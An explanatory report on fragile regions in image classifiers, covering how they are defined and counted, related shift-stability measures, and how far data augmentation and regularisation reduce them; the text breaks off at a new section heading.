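# Fragile regions in image classifiers: how far data augmentation and regularisation reduce them, and how far networks remain from human recognition

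## What is a fragile image region?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and names the object in it. The best classifiers make few mistakes on standard tests, yet their answers can depend on exactly where a picture is cropped. *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix, 2019) includes an example with two crops of the same photograph, the second two pixels narrower and two pixels shorter than the first. Most people would not notice the difference, but ResNet, a widely used classifier, names the object correctly in the larger crop and gets it wrong in the smaller one.

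A fragile region is a part of a photograph whose classification changes between right and wrong when the region moves or shrinks very slightly. Srivastava and colleagues call this a "fragile recognition image".

More recent models show similar instability. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) cut 32 crops from one photograph of a golf ball, 256 pixels on a side. Each crop was 224 pixels square, lay slightly further to the side than the last, and showed the whole ball. DINOv2, a large vision model from Meta, gave "golf ball" a high probability in some crops and a much lower one in others only a few pixels away. Shifman and Weiss plot this probability rather than the predicted label, so the example shows that the model's confidence changed, but not necessarily its label.

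### Classifiers, crops and accuracy

The classifiers in this report are deep neural networks, which process an image through layers of simple arithmetic steps. Their behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train a network on labelled photographs by repeatedly making small changes to its weights so that it gives the correct label more often. For a new photograph, the network returns a score for every label, and researchers usually read the scores as probabilities. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in much of the work on fragile regions, has 1,000 labels in its standard form.

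Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the highest-scoring label is right. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right label is among the five highest-scoring, a more lenient measure that is sensible when the labels include dozens of dog breeds. Srivastava and colleagues used top-5 accuracy on ImageNet and top-1 accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories.

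The choice affects how much a flip from right to wrong means. Under top-5 scoring, a region can flip because the correct label slipped from fifth place to sixth, which can take only a small change in confidence. But Srivastava and colleagues also mapped the network's confidence in the correct label across whole photographs and found frequent sharp drops between regions one or two pixels apart, which near-ties cannot explain.

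Most classifiers receive only a crop, a rectangular piece of the full photograph. In the standard ImageNet procedure, as Shifman and Weiss describe it, software resizes the photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, cuts out a square of 224 by 224 and passes only that square to the network. If the square moves one pixel to the right, the crop loses its leftmost column of pixels, gains a new column on the right, and every other pixel shifts one place to the left. Of the 50,176 pixels in the crop, 224 are new, less than half of one percent. Much the same happens when a camera turns by a tiny angle.

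The design of image classifiers and the way engineers train them both gave good reason to expect that such a change would make no difference. Many classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, so a pattern should produce the same response wherever it sits. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) traces this expectation to the neocognitron, an early network by Kunihiko Fukushima, who argued that shifting a pattern would not affect the final layer's response.

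### Data augmentation and regularisation

Data augmentation is training on altered copies of the training pictures. The most common alteration is the random crop. Each time a photograph is used in training, the software selects a piece of random size and position, so over many rounds the network receives the same object at many scales and in many places. As Azulay and Weiss explain, one would naturally expect this training to teach a network to give the same answer however the image is shifted. Other common alterations are mirror images and changes of brightness or contrast.

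Regularisation is a broader word, for any constraint that engineers impose during training in order to improve performance on new pictures. A network with millions of weights can fit its training pictures very closely, accidental quirks included, and then do badly on pictures from outside the training set. Weight decay counters this with a penalty on large weights. Instead of minimising only the error on the training pictures, E(w), the training procedure minimises

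E(w) + λ Σ wᵢ²

where the wᵢ are the individual weights and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. Dropout works differently: at each training step it switches off a random selection of the network's units, so that the final answer cannot come to hang on any one of them. Srivastava and colleagues also count distortions such as reflections and altered brightness among their regularisers, although many people would file those under data augmentation.

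If a network's classification flips when one column of pixels changes, the network has presumably learned something too specific to its training images. Data augmentation and regularisation are both meant to discourage this, which makes them reasonable remedies to try on fragile regions.

### Minimal images in human vision

The idea of a fragile region grew out of an experiment on people. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision* (2016), Ullman, Assif and colleagues asked whether the human visual system and computer models recognise objects by the same features. They reduced a picture bit by bit until recognition failed.

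The researchers started from ten greyscale images, each showing an object from a different class. They made slightly reduced versions of each image by cropping it or lowering its resolution, which blurs the picture. If at least half of the people who viewed a version could name the object, the researchers made five further reductions of that version and tested those on new people. They repeated this for each recognisable version, stopping at any patch that people still recognised but whose five reductions all fell below the 50% mark. Such a patch is called a minimal image, or in the original terminology a "minimal recognizable configuration".

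The 50% mark is a convention, but Ullman, Assif and colleagues report in an online summary of *Atoms Of Recognition In Human And Computer Vision* that the results do not depend on its exact value. About 14,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, together judged 3,553 different patches with no time limit. The researchers smoothly enlarged every patch to 100 by 100 pixels so that nobody failed merely because a patch was tiny on the screen.

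The experiment needed so many people because each saw only one patch from each image and never took part again. Ullman explains in the lecture *Atoms of Recognition* that someone who has already recognised a fuller version of a patch will recognise the reduced one from memory.

Recognition fell sharply as the patches shrank. For each minimal image, Ullman and colleagues took the largest drop in recognition rate between it and any of its five descendants, and the average drop was 0.57. With a drop of that size, if 80 in 100 viewers could name a patch, only 23 could name a nearly identical one. They explain this by a loss of redundancy. A full photograph of an eagle offers so many clues that losing one makes little difference, but in a minimal image every remaining clue is necessary. The drops also occurred at the same patches for different viewers, which suggests that people use much the same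 visual features despite their different visual experience.

Ullman and colleagues then gave the patches to computer models. One was HMAX, a model of the visual pathway in primates; three more worked from image features that engineers had designed by hand; and one was a deep convolutional network. The measure for comparing them with people was the recognition gap, which Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, explain with a small example. If 90% of people recognise the minimal image and 20% recognise the slightly reduced version, the gap is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. In the 2016 comparison the gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the models. (The 0.57 above is a separate statistic from the human experiment, so the two human figures need not match.)

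The models' gap of 0.14 mostly reflects poor performance on the minimal images rather than steadiness, since a model that already fails on the larger patch cannot do much worse on the smaller one. The gap also varied widely, with a spread of 0.24 around that figure. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features and processes that the models lacked.

People show the same pattern when recognising actions in video. In *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026) cropped 36 short first-person kitchen videos in stages and asked more than 3,000 people to name the action. Human recognition fell steeply just below the minimal crop, often when cropping removed the hand or the object in it. Recognition by Side4Video, a recent video model, declined more gradually, and the model's confidence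 sometimes rose as the crops got smaller.

Both studies, though, chose their crops based on people's failures, so neither result rules out that a network has sharp drops of its own elsewhere in the image.

### From minimal images to fragile regions

Srivastava and colleagues searched for those drops in networks. Neither fatigue nor memory of earlier regions affects a network's classifications, so they could test every possible square of a given size without a search tree.

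Their definition uses two small changes to a region. A shift moves the region by one pixel. A shrink takes two pixels off its side length while keeping it inside its old boundary. For a region 100 pixels on a side, a sideways shift replaces 1% of the pixels and a shrink removes just under 4%. A region can shift in several directions and shrink in several ways, so the definition has two grades. A region is loosely fragile if at least one small change flips the result, and strictly fragile if every small change does.

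The strictly fragile region under shrinking is the closest equivalent of the human minimal image, because every reduced version of a minimal image must also fail to be recognised. The full definition of a fragile region is broader. It covers shifts as well as shrinks, and a loosely fragile region needs only one failing neighbour. The change can go in either direction, so a region that the network gets wrong also counts as fragile if a small shift or shrink makes the answer right. Fragile regions can also be any size. Human minimal images occur only when little of the object is visible, so Srivastava and colleagues think the broader definition has no use in the study of human vision. It is useful for networks because their fragile regions can cover most of the photograph.

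The two ideas do not match exactly. Blurring was one of the reductions in the human experiment but is not part of the definition for networks. "Failing" also means different things for humans and networks. A human recognition rate is an average over many viewers, whereas a trained network ordinarily gives the same answer to the same region every time. Its result is therefore either right or wrong, and a modest change in its scores can switch it from one to the other.

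Like Srivastava and colleagues, Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020) found that machines have something like minimal images. In *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, they built computational versions of the human minimal image and found that recognition dropped sharply there too.

### How fragile regions differ from adversarial examples

Fragile regions look similar to a better-known weakness of neural networks, adversarial examples. These are pictures that someone has altered, by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that a network gets them wrong. The alteration is synthetic, and typically an algorithm calculates which changes to the pixel values will increase the network's error the most and adds them to the picture.

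With a fragile region, the region that the network gets right and the one that it gets wrong are both plain pieces of the same natural photograph, with nothing added. The column of pixels that enters after a shift was already part of the photograph. Software usually stretches a region to fit the network's input, which does alter the pixels, but Srivastava and colleagues got the same results when they cut regions that were already the right size and skipped the stretching.

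An attacker also does more searching, looking through an enormous space of possible alterations for one that works on a particular picture. Azulay and Weiss, who measured how often one-pixel changes alter a network's answer, stress that they fixed the change in advance and applied it to every image. The test for loose fragility allows slightly more searching, since it counts a region if any one of several small changes alters the result. But trying a few neighbouring crops still involves far less searching than tuning thousands of pixel values.

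This kind of failure can therefore occur without an attacker. A slight turn of the camera or a different crop by the software could cause it. It also affects programs that locate objects within a picture, not only those that give the whole picture one label. When Srivastava and colleagues gave YOLO, a widely used object detector, two windows of 200 by 200 pixels that lay one row apart, it drew very different boxes and gave their labels very different scores.

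Srivastava and colleagues concluded that data augmentation and regularisation reduce the number of fragile regions, but leave networks with far more of them than people have. The comparison with people is harder to establish than the reduction. People have minimal images too, so the human level is not zero, and measuring it requires a test that treats people and networks alike.

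## How are fragile regions counted, and how common are they?

Srivastava and colleagues counted fragile regions by exhaustive search. They chose a region size, ran a network on every square of that size in a photograph, and compared the result for each square with the results for squares that differed from it by one small change.

### From photograph to correctness map

They express the region size as a proportion of the photograph's shorter side:

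P = S / min(h, w)

S is the side of the square region in pixels, and h and w are the height and width of the photograph. For a photograph 375 pixels high and 500 wide, the side is 75 pixels when P = 20% and 300 pixels when P = 80%.

Because P compares lengths rather than areas, it makes regions sound larger than they are. The 75-pixel square covers 3% of this photograph and the 300-pixel square covers 48%. Srivastava and colleagues describe regions at P = 80% as covering almost the entire image, but such a region leaves out more than a third of even a square photograph.

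Software cuts out each region, resizes it to the network's input size and passes it to the network to classify. The correctness map is a grid with one cell for each position of the region, and each cell records whether the network classified that region correctly. Each region must fit inside the photograph, so the map is smaller than the photograph, with (h − S) × (w − S) cells. In the example, that makes 300 × 425 = 127,500 cells at P = 20% and 75 × 200 = 15,000 at P = 80%.

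The search took about five minutes per photograph on eight Nvidia K80 graphics processors. No experiment on people could follow the same procedure, because the example's map at P = 20% has about 36 times as many cells as the whole 2016 human experiment had patches.

### The four types

The next step is to compare neighbours. Let c(r) be 1 if the network classifies region r correctly and 0 if it does not, and let N(r) be the set of regions that one small change to r can produce. Then

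- r is loosely fragile if c(r′) ≠ c(r) for at least one r′ in N(r);
- r is strictly fragile if c(r′) ≠ c(r) for every r′ in N(r).

For shifts, N(r) consists of the neighbouring cells in the same correctness map. Shrinks need a second map, made with squares of side S − 2. Each smaller square fits inside the original in nine positions (three across by three down), so each cell of the first map has up to nine counterparts in the second.

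The two kinds of change and two grades give four types of fragile region: loose shift, strict shift, loose shrink and strict shrink. The rate for each type is the share of all regions of a given size that are fragile in that sense.

### What the count measures

A toy example makes it clearer what such a rate measures. Suppose that a photograph has only 25 possible regions, that a region can shift only up, down, left or right, and that the network gets the central nine regions right (1) and the rest wrong (0):

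```
0 0 0 0 0
0 1 1 1 0
0 1 1 1 0
0 1 1 1 0
0 0 0 0 0
```

The cell in the middle has four correct neighbours, so it is stable. The other eight correct cells each have at least one error as a neighbour. Of the 16 errors, 12 have a correct neighbour, and the four in the corners of the map do not. That makes 8 + 12 = 20 loosely fragile regions out of 25. None is strictly fragile, because every cell has at least one neighbour with the same result.

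Now suppose the network classifies only the central region correctly. That region is strictly fragile, since all four shifts lead to an error. Its four neighbours are loosely fragile, and the other 20 regions are stable.

The loose count depends on the length of the border between success and failure. In the first map the border is 12 cell edges long, with a cell on either side of each edge. Adding up both sides gives 24, but this counts the block's four corner cells twice, so the loose count is 20. A larger block has less border relative to its area. A k × k block (k ≥ 2) that lies inside the map contains k² correct regions and produces 8k − 4 loosely fragile ones.

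Two networks with the same accuracy can therefore have very different rates of fragile regions. In a map of 100 by 100 cells, if the correct cells form a single 50 by 50 block, accuracy is 25% and 396 regions (4%) are loosely fragile. If the 2,500 correct cells are instead spaced out on every second row and every second column, accuracy is still 25%, but 75% of the regions are loosely fragile and 25% are strictly fragile.

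The rate therefore measures how broken up a network's successes are. A perfect network has no fragile regions, but neither does a network that fails everywhere, so a low rate is a good sign only if accuracy is high. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, for example, Srivastava and colleagues found fewer fragile regions at the smallest sizes because the network got so few of those regions right.

Srivastava and colleagues found that changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right were about equally common in every condition they tested, as they had expected. For shifts, this is largely due to geometry rather than to anything particular about networks, because every stretch of the border has a success on one side and a failure on the other.

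The loose rate also rises with the number of shifts that count as small changes. If diagonal shifts count too, the four corner cells of the first toy map become loosely fragile, and the total rises from 20 to 24 out of 25. Srivastava and colleagues say only that a region can shift "in various directions", so anyone repeating the count would have to settle which directions to include before comparing results with theirs.

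### Frequencies on ImageNet

The main count used 500 photographs drawn at random from ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 pictures that researchers keep out of training. The photographs came from ten broad categories: dogs, snakes, monkeys, fish, vegetables, musical instruments, boats, land vehicles, drinks and furniture. The networks tested were VGG-16, Inception and ResNet, all convolutional and in wide use at the time. Scoring was top-5, meaning that an answer counted as correct if the true label was among the network's five highest-scoring labels.

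All three networks had fragile regions at every size tested, and ResNet had the most. At P = 80%, almost one in 50 of its regions was loosely fragile under shrinking.

The figures for P = 20% are inconsistent. Srivastava and colleagues write that fragile regions are eight times as frequent at this size, but also that they make up almost two in 25 regions. Eight times the rate for large regions, one in 50, is 16%, whereas two in 25 is 8%, only four times that rate. At least one of the three numbers must be wrong. Depending on which, ResNet's loose rate is 1% or 2% for large regions and 8% or 16% for small ones.

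Even the lowest of these rates amounts to many regions. In the 375-by-500-pixel photograph, 8% of the small regions would be about 10,000, and 1% of the large ones would be 150.

Strict fragility is much rarer. For ResNet at P = 20%, Srivastava and colleagues report that 0.4% of regions are strictly fragile under shrinking, which would still be about 500 regions in the example photograph. The strict rate also falls as regions grow, and rates for shifts follow the same pattern as for shrinks.

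Small regions are more fragile partly because the same change in pixels removes a larger share of their area. Taking two pixels off the side of a 75-pixel square removes 5.3% of its area, compared with 1.3% for a 300-pixel square. Because this difference is fourfold, the discrepancy in the published figures affects how to interpret them. The relative size of the change could account for all of a fourfold rise in the loose rate between the two sizes, but an eightfold rise would mean that small regions are more fragile for some further reason. Srivastava and colleagues suggest one possible reason, that a larger region usually has room for more of the high-level features that identify an object.

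Resizing makes a one-pixel shift in the photograph larger in the network's input when the region is small. VGG-16 takes inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, so resizing enlarges a 75-pixel region about three times. A one-pixel shift then becomes three pixels in the input, compared with three-quarters of a pixel for a 300-pixel region.

This suggests that the resizing software may cause the fragility. The control without resizing is evidence against this, but its regions were 224 pixels on a side, or P = 60% in a photograph 375 pixels high, so it does not cover the small regions that need the most enlargement. As a second control, Srivastava and colleagues also tested small regions of CIFAR-10 images by surrounding them with black pixels instead of enlarging them, and reached the same conclusions. Together, the controls make it unlikely that resizing is the main cause.

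### Where fragile regions lie

Most fragile regions lie within the outline of the object, but some lie in the background. This can happen because a network can sometimes recognise an object from its surroundings alone. For example, if most training pictures of a certain fish show it in an angler's hands, the network may give the fish's label to a crop that shows only the hands. Srivastava and colleagues attribute such successes to biases in the image datasets.

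A flip in a background region is weaker evidence of a problem with object recognition than a flip in an object region, because the correct answer in the background region was partly luck. The published rates count both kinds of region together.

The example pairs also differ with the size of the region. Srivastava and colleagues note that at P = 20%, the fragile regions often sit near the edge of the object and contain only a fraction of it. These examples include a sturgeon, a rocking chair and an accordion, and a person might struggle with some of them too. At P = 60%, the regions show more of the object, but they tend to contain several objects or things that the network has no label for, such as people. Examples include an artichoke, a beer bottle and a fire truck. In a crowded scene, other labels are plausible besides the right one, and a small change can be enough to alter the ranking.

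### Where in the network the difference arises

Srivastava and colleagues took pairs of image regions one pixel apart, one classified correctly and the other not, to find where in VGG-16 the responses to them diverge. At several layers, they compared the regions' activation maps, which show how strongly the network's filters respond at each position in the image. In every case they examined, the maps looked the same in the first layers and clearly different in the last ones, so the difference grows as the layers process the image.

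Azulay and Weiss measured this growth by training a separate classifier on the output of each intermediate layer of three networks and checking how often a one-pixel shift changed its prediction. The rate was below 5% for early layers and rose with depth. This is stronger evidence than the activation maps, because it is a rate over many images, while the maps are examples judged by eye.

The results for the object detector YOLO are also only examples. Srivastava and colleagues did not count how often moving the window by one row changes YOLO's output, so the examples show that detectors can fail in this way, but not that they often do.

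### Related measures of stability

Most later research uses one or more of several measures based on whether a small shift changes the network's output, instead of counting fragile regions. An exhaustive search takes a lot of computation, and many researchers want one figure per model that they can compute from a single crop of each test image.

**Probability of a top-1 change.** Azulay and Weiss applied one fixed change of a single pixel to each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and recorded how often the highest-scoring label changed:

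P(top-1 change) = share of images I for which f(I′) ≠ f(I)

where f(I) is the top label for image I and I′ is the altered image. In their crop protocol, they cut a square of random size and position from the photograph, resized it to 224 by 224 pixels, and then moved the square one pixel diagonally. In another protocol they reduced the whole photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, so that nothing entered or left the picture.

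For ResNet-50, a 50-layer ResNet, the crop protocol changed the label 6.1% of the time with the trained weights from one software package and 14% with the weights from another. On the black background, the rates were 20% and 29%. The same architecture can therefore have quite different rates depending on the details of training and testing.

Azulay and Weiss also computed the **mean absolute change** to check that near-ties did not explain these changes. This is the average of |p(I′) − p(I)|, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the label it ranked first for the original image. For ResNet-50 under the crop protocol, it was 4.0 percentage points with one set of weights and 5.8 with the other.

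**Consistency.** Shifman and Weiss define this as the chance that the output stays the same under a random shift from an allowed range:

consistency = E over I and Δ of [ f(I) = f(T(I, Δ)) ]

E is the average, T(I, Δ) is image I shifted by Δ, and the bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. When the range contains a single shift, consistency is one minus the probability of a top-1 change.

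**Worst-case shift robustness.** Here an image counts as stable only if its output survives every shift in the range:

worst-case robustness = E over I of [ minimum over Δ of ( f(I) = f(T(I, Δ)) ) ]

Worst-case robustness can never be higher than consistency, and it can be much lower. In the first toy map, 12 of the 40 pairs of adjacent cells disagree, so a random shift leaves the result unchanged 70% of the time, but only five of the 25 regions (20%) keep the same result under every shift. Loose fragility is the counterpart of worst-case robustness, since a single failing neighbour is enough to make a region loosely fragile. Neither measure has a counterpart to strict fragility.

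Shifman and Weiss found that ResNet-50 had a consistency of 94.5% and a worst-case robustness of 86.5% under crop shifts of one pixel. When they allowed shifts of up to nine pixels, consistency fell to 91.6% and worst-case robustness to 69.8%. Worst-case robustness falls faster because a wider range gives the network many more chances to fail on each image.

Shifman and Weiss also applied both measures to a network's representation, the list of 512 to 2,048 numbers that it computes before the label. For each picture, they used these numbers to find the most similar one among 1,300 others of the same class, then checked whether a shifted copy had the same match. ResNet-50's consistency for one-pixel shifts was 76.0%, and its worst-case robustness was 46.3%. The test is harsh because a tiny change can reverse the ranking of two candidates that are almost equally similar. It is useful because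 other programs often take the representation as input and never use the label.

Research on vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture, uses similar measures under different names. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) defines the **instance flip rate** as the share of all altered copies that change the model's answer, and **image vulnerability** as the share of images for which at least one altered copy does so.

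They tested a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, with eight cyclic shifts of 4 to 16 pixels to the left or right. The flip rate was 6.2% and the vulnerability 16.8%. If flips occurred independently, the eight shifts would affect about 40% of images rather than 16.8%, so the flips must be concentrated in a minority of images.

The same experiment shows how much a worst-case figure depends on the number of attempts. Rotating each image by 30 degrees, once in each direction, changed 12.2% of answers, twice the rate for shifts. But vulnerability to rotation was 16.6%, slightly lower than for shifts, because the experiment tried only two rotations per image, compared with eight shifts.

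Shifts turned 694 correct answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right. These changes would nearly cancel out in a comparison of accuracy before and after shifting, so ordinary accuracy tests can miss this kind of instability.

**Adversarial accuracy** is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every shift in a range. An image that always gets the same wrong label counts as a failure here, although it counts as stable under worst-case robustness. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) used this measure on XCiT-Nano, a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches), which they had trained. It classified 70.4% of unshifted ImageNet pictures correctly and had a consistency of 83.7% under random cyclic shifts, but only 50.9% of pictures stayed correct under every cyclic shift of up to six pixels in each direction.

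| Measure | What the test compares | Small changes tried | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose fragile-region rate | Right or wrong, top-5 | Any of several shrinks | ResNet, P = 20%: 8% or 16% of regions change |
| Strict fragile-region rate | Right or wrong, top-5 | All of several shrinks | ResNet, P = 20%: 0.4% of regions change |
| Probability of a top-1 change | Top label | One fixed shift | ResNet-50: 6.1% or 14% of images change |
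| Consistency | Top label or representation | One random shift | ResNet-50, one pixel: 94.5% of labels stay the same |
| Worst-case shift robustness | Top label or representation | Every shift in a range | ResNet-50, one pixel: 86.5% of labels stay the same |
| Image vulnerability | Chosen answer | Any of eight shifts | Qwen3-VL-2B: 16.8% of images change |
| Adversarial accuracy | Correct label | Every shift in a range | XCiT-Nano, six pixels: 50.9% of images stay correct |

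### Why the figures are not interchangeable

Measures of nearly the same thing give similar results. Shifman and Weiss report 94.5% one-pixel consistency for ResNet-50, or 5.5% inconsistency, close to the 6.1% that Azulay and Weiss found with one of their two sets of weights. ResNet's loose fragile-region rate at P = 80% is lower, at most about 2%, even though each region has several chances to flip under that measure, which should raise the rate. Something else must be lowering it, so the difference does not show that the large regions in the 2019 count were three times as stable.

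The count depends on how a change is defined. A region is fragile only if the network's answer changes between correct and incorrect. If a network calls a picture of a macaque a baboon and then, after a one-pixel change in the region, a gibbon, the top label has changed but the region is not fragile. Top-5 scoring hides more changes, because the top label can change while the correct one stays among the first five. Srivastava and colleagues counted changes both ways in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Among the smallest regions, changes in correctness became rarer as size fell, while changes of label became more common.

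The measured rate also depends on which regions are counted. The exhaustive search includes every position, and many small regions contain little or none of the object. The network misclassifies most of these even when they are shifted, so they count as stable. If half the regions in a photograph were of this kind, an overall rate of 8% would mean a rate of 16% among the rest. Shifman and Weiss instead used only pictures in which the object stays inside every crop.

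Finally, the shifts differ. A cyclic shift rearranges the existing pixels, while a crop shift brings in new ones, so a network that is completely stable under cyclic shifts can still fail under crop shifts. A one-pixel shift is also larger relative to a small region than to a large one. A fall in any of these figures is therefore evidence of improvement only when the images, the region size and the set of shifts stay the same.

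## Do data augmentation and regularisation reduce their number?

Data augmentation and regularisation both reduced the number of fragile regions in the one experiment that counted them with and without these remedies. Srivastava and colleagues trained versions of a small network that differed in the remedies used, then counted each version's fragile regions. It is harder to tell how much steadier the remedies made the network, because they also made it more accurate, and a change in accuracy alters the number of fragile regions even when the network is no steadier than before.

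### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Testing a remedy requires training the same network with and without it. Srivastava and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, which they chose for convenience. It has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures, each 32 pixels on a side. They copied a scaled-down version of AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition, from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). This smaller network has two convolutional layers, each followed by pooling (which keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood) and normalisation (which rescales the responses). Two fully connected layers then combine responses from across the picture. The network has about 1.4 million weights.

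Srivastava and colleagues switched off all data augmentation and regularisation by default, then tested four additions:

- crops of at least a given size, added to the training set;
- weight decay;
- dropout;
- distortions, such as mirror images and changes of brightness or contrast.

The first is their data augmentation, and the rest are their regularisers. Their description of the crops is slightly unclear. The main text says that they added fragile regions to the training set, which would mean training on the kind of region that had caused trouble. A caption says that they added crops of the same sizes as the fragile regions, which would be closer to ordinary random cropping.

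The count used the same method as on ImageNet, but with top-1 scoring. The smallest regions were 12 pixels on a side (P = 37.5%), or 14% of the picture's area. The changes described as small are fairly large at this size. Moving a 12-pixel region by one pixel replaces 8.3% of its content, and shrinking it by two pixels removes 31% of its area. For the 75-pixel ImageNet region in the earlier example, the same changes replace 1.3% of the content and remove 5.3% of the area.

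### How far the number fell

Data augmentation and regularisation both clearly lowered the loose shift rate, and they also lowered the loose shrink rate. The largest improvement came at a region size of 12 pixels, where each approach cut fragile regions by "more than 12%". Srivastava and colleagues show the rates for each region size only in graphs, and their text gives no other figure for the size of the effect.

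They do not say whether the 12% fall is in percentage points or relative. If 40% of the regions had been fragile, a fall of 12 percentage points would leave 28%, and a relative fall of 12% would leave about 35%. The phrase "12% of FRIs" literally describes a relative fall, but the graphs plot percentages, so the figure could instead be a difference in points.

Many fragile regions remained under either reading, and Srivastava and colleagues describe the remaining failure rate as high.

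The network without crops was trained only on whole pictures, so small patches enlarged to fill its input were unfamiliar. Some of the improvement from training on crops may therefore come simply from familiarity with small patches. Familiarity cannot explain everything, though, because regularisation also produced a fall of more than 12% at 12 pixels.

Among the regularisers, dropout helped most on its own, but this may be true only of this kind of network. *SHADE* (Blot, Robert and colleagues, 2018) compared dropout and weight decay on several networks, also on CIFAR-10, though it measured accuracy rather than fragility. On a network similar to AlexNet, dropout raised accuracy from 83.3% to 86.0%, and weight decay raised it only to 83.5%. On a small Inception network, weight decay raised accuracy from 91.2% to 92.9%, and dropout raised it only to 91.3%. Weight decay also did better on a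 ResNet.

One possible reason dropout makes the small AlexNet more stable is that most of its weights appear to be in the fully connected layers, where engineers usually apply dropout. The network's published total of 1,387,786 weights exactly matches a design with 64 filters in each convolutional layer, and in that design the fully connected layers hold about 92% of the weights. Later networks such as ResNet have few weights in these layers, so they might gain less stability from dropout.

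### How accuracy changes the count

The smallest CIFAR-10 regions were fragile less often because the network got so few of them right. Accuracy also affects any comparison of the remedies, because they raised it on crops. A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let p be the share of regions that the network gets right, and let r be the correlation between the results for neighbouring regions. If r is 1, neighbours always have the same result. If r is 0, the result for one region gives no information about the next. The chance that both of two neighbours are correct is then

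P(both correct) = p² + r p(1 − p)

Two neighbours differ when exactly one of them is correct. Either could be the correct one, so

P(differ) = 2[p − P(both correct)] = 2p(1 − p)(1 − r)

The last factor, 1 − r, depends on stability. The factor p(1 − p) depends only on accuracy. It is largest when the network gets half the regions right and falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%.

Suppose r is 0.9. If the network gets half the regions right, 5% of neighbouring pairs differ. If accuracy rises to 80% and r stays the same, 3.2% differ. Flips have fallen by more than a third, although the results for neighbouring regions are no more closely related than before.

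The formula gives the rate for single pairs of neighbours. The loose rate is higher, and its exact value depends on how the correct regions cluster, but it generally rises and falls with the single-pair rate.

Higher accuracy could explain a noticeable fall in the number of fragile regions among large ones. For whole pictures, Zhang and colleagues measured the small AlexNet's accuracy at 76.1% with neither random crops nor weight decay, 77.4% with weight decay, 79.7% with crops and 81.2% with both. If r stayed constant, the rise from 76.1% to 81.2% would reduce flips by 16%, so a 12% relative fall in flips among near-complete pictures would be weak evidence of better stability.

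The largest fall, however, was at 12 pixels, where the effect of accuracy probably goes the other way. As regions shrank below 20 pixels, changes of label became more common but changes between right and wrong became rarer. Neighbouring small regions were evidently not more alike, so changes between right and wrong must have become rarer because p(1 − p) shrank. That factor shrinks with falling accuracy only when accuracy is below one half, which implies that the network got fewer than half of the 12-pixel regions right.

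When accuracy is below one half, raising it towards one half produces more flips if r stays the same. With r at 0.9, a rise in accuracy from 20% to 40% would increase the share of differing pairs from 3.2% to 4.8%. The remedies raised accuracy, but the number of fragile regions fell. Unless accuracy ended up as far above one half as it had been below, the results for neighbouring regions must have become more closely related. The fall at 12 pixels is therefore the experiment's best evidence that the remedies improve stability itself.

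### Stability at equal accuracy

A cleaner test would compare two networks with the same accuracy at each region size, one trained with a remedy and one without. Researchers could match their accuracy by training the first network less or giving the second more data. They would need several training runs of each, since two runs of the same procedure can differ a little.

A simpler option is to calculate r from the existing correctness maps. Each map contains both the share of correct regions, p, and the share of neighbouring pairs that differ, d. Rearranging the formula gives

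r = 1 − d / [2p(1 − p)]

For example, if a remedy raised accuracy from 30% to 40% and cut differing pairs from 8% to 6%, r would rise from 0.81 to 0.875. Matching accuracy is still safer than correcting for it with a formula, because r can change with accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues neither matched accuracy nor corrected for it, and no one else seems to have counted fragile regions at matched accuracy.

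The closest evidence comes from a test of whole pictures in Richard Zhang's *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019). Zhang trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without random shifts of the training pictures. He then made two randomly shifted copies of each test picture and recorded how often both received the same label. The shifts were cyclic, so pixels leaving one side reappeared on the other.

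Some of Zhang's networks also had internal blurring filters, which make a network steadier without changing its training pictures. With these filters, accuracy was almost the same whether or not training included shifts. Comparing the two cases therefore comes close to testing data augmentation at matched accuracy, although Zhang did not design the comparison for that purpose.

The last column of the table below shows how many labels would change if training with shifts had affected only accuracy. It is the rate without shift training multiplied by the change in p(1 − p).

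| Network | Accuracy on shifted pictures, without → with shift training | Label changes, without → with shift training | Label changes expected from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 87.4% → 93.8% | 11.9% → 3.4% | 6.3% |
| VGG, medium blur | 92.6% → 93.2% | 3.7% → 1.6% | 3.4% |
| VGG, strong blur | 93.0% → 93.2% | 1.9% → 1.2% | 1.8% |
| DenseNet | 92.3% → 94.4% | 5.2% → 2.3% | 3.9% |

Higher accuracy could explain about two-thirds of the fall in label changes for the ordinary VGG. It explains very little for the VGG with medium blur, because accuracy rose by only 0.6 percentage points while label changes fell by more than half. In all four networks, training with shifts improved stability by more than the gain in accuracy would predict.

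The last column may even overstate accuracy's contribution. Training the ordinary VGG with shifts raised its accuracy by 1.8 points on unshifted pictures, from 91.6% to 93.4%, and by 6.4 points on shifted ones. Much of the larger gain must have come from the network no longer failing when a picture moved, so that part was a result of better stability rather than a separate cause.

The calculation is approximate because the formula concerns right and wrong answers, while Zhang counted all changes of label, including those from one wrong label to another. More importantly, cyclic shifts add no new content. The table shows that data augmentation can make a network steadier when a picture moves, but not how much this helps when part of an object leaves the view.

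### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

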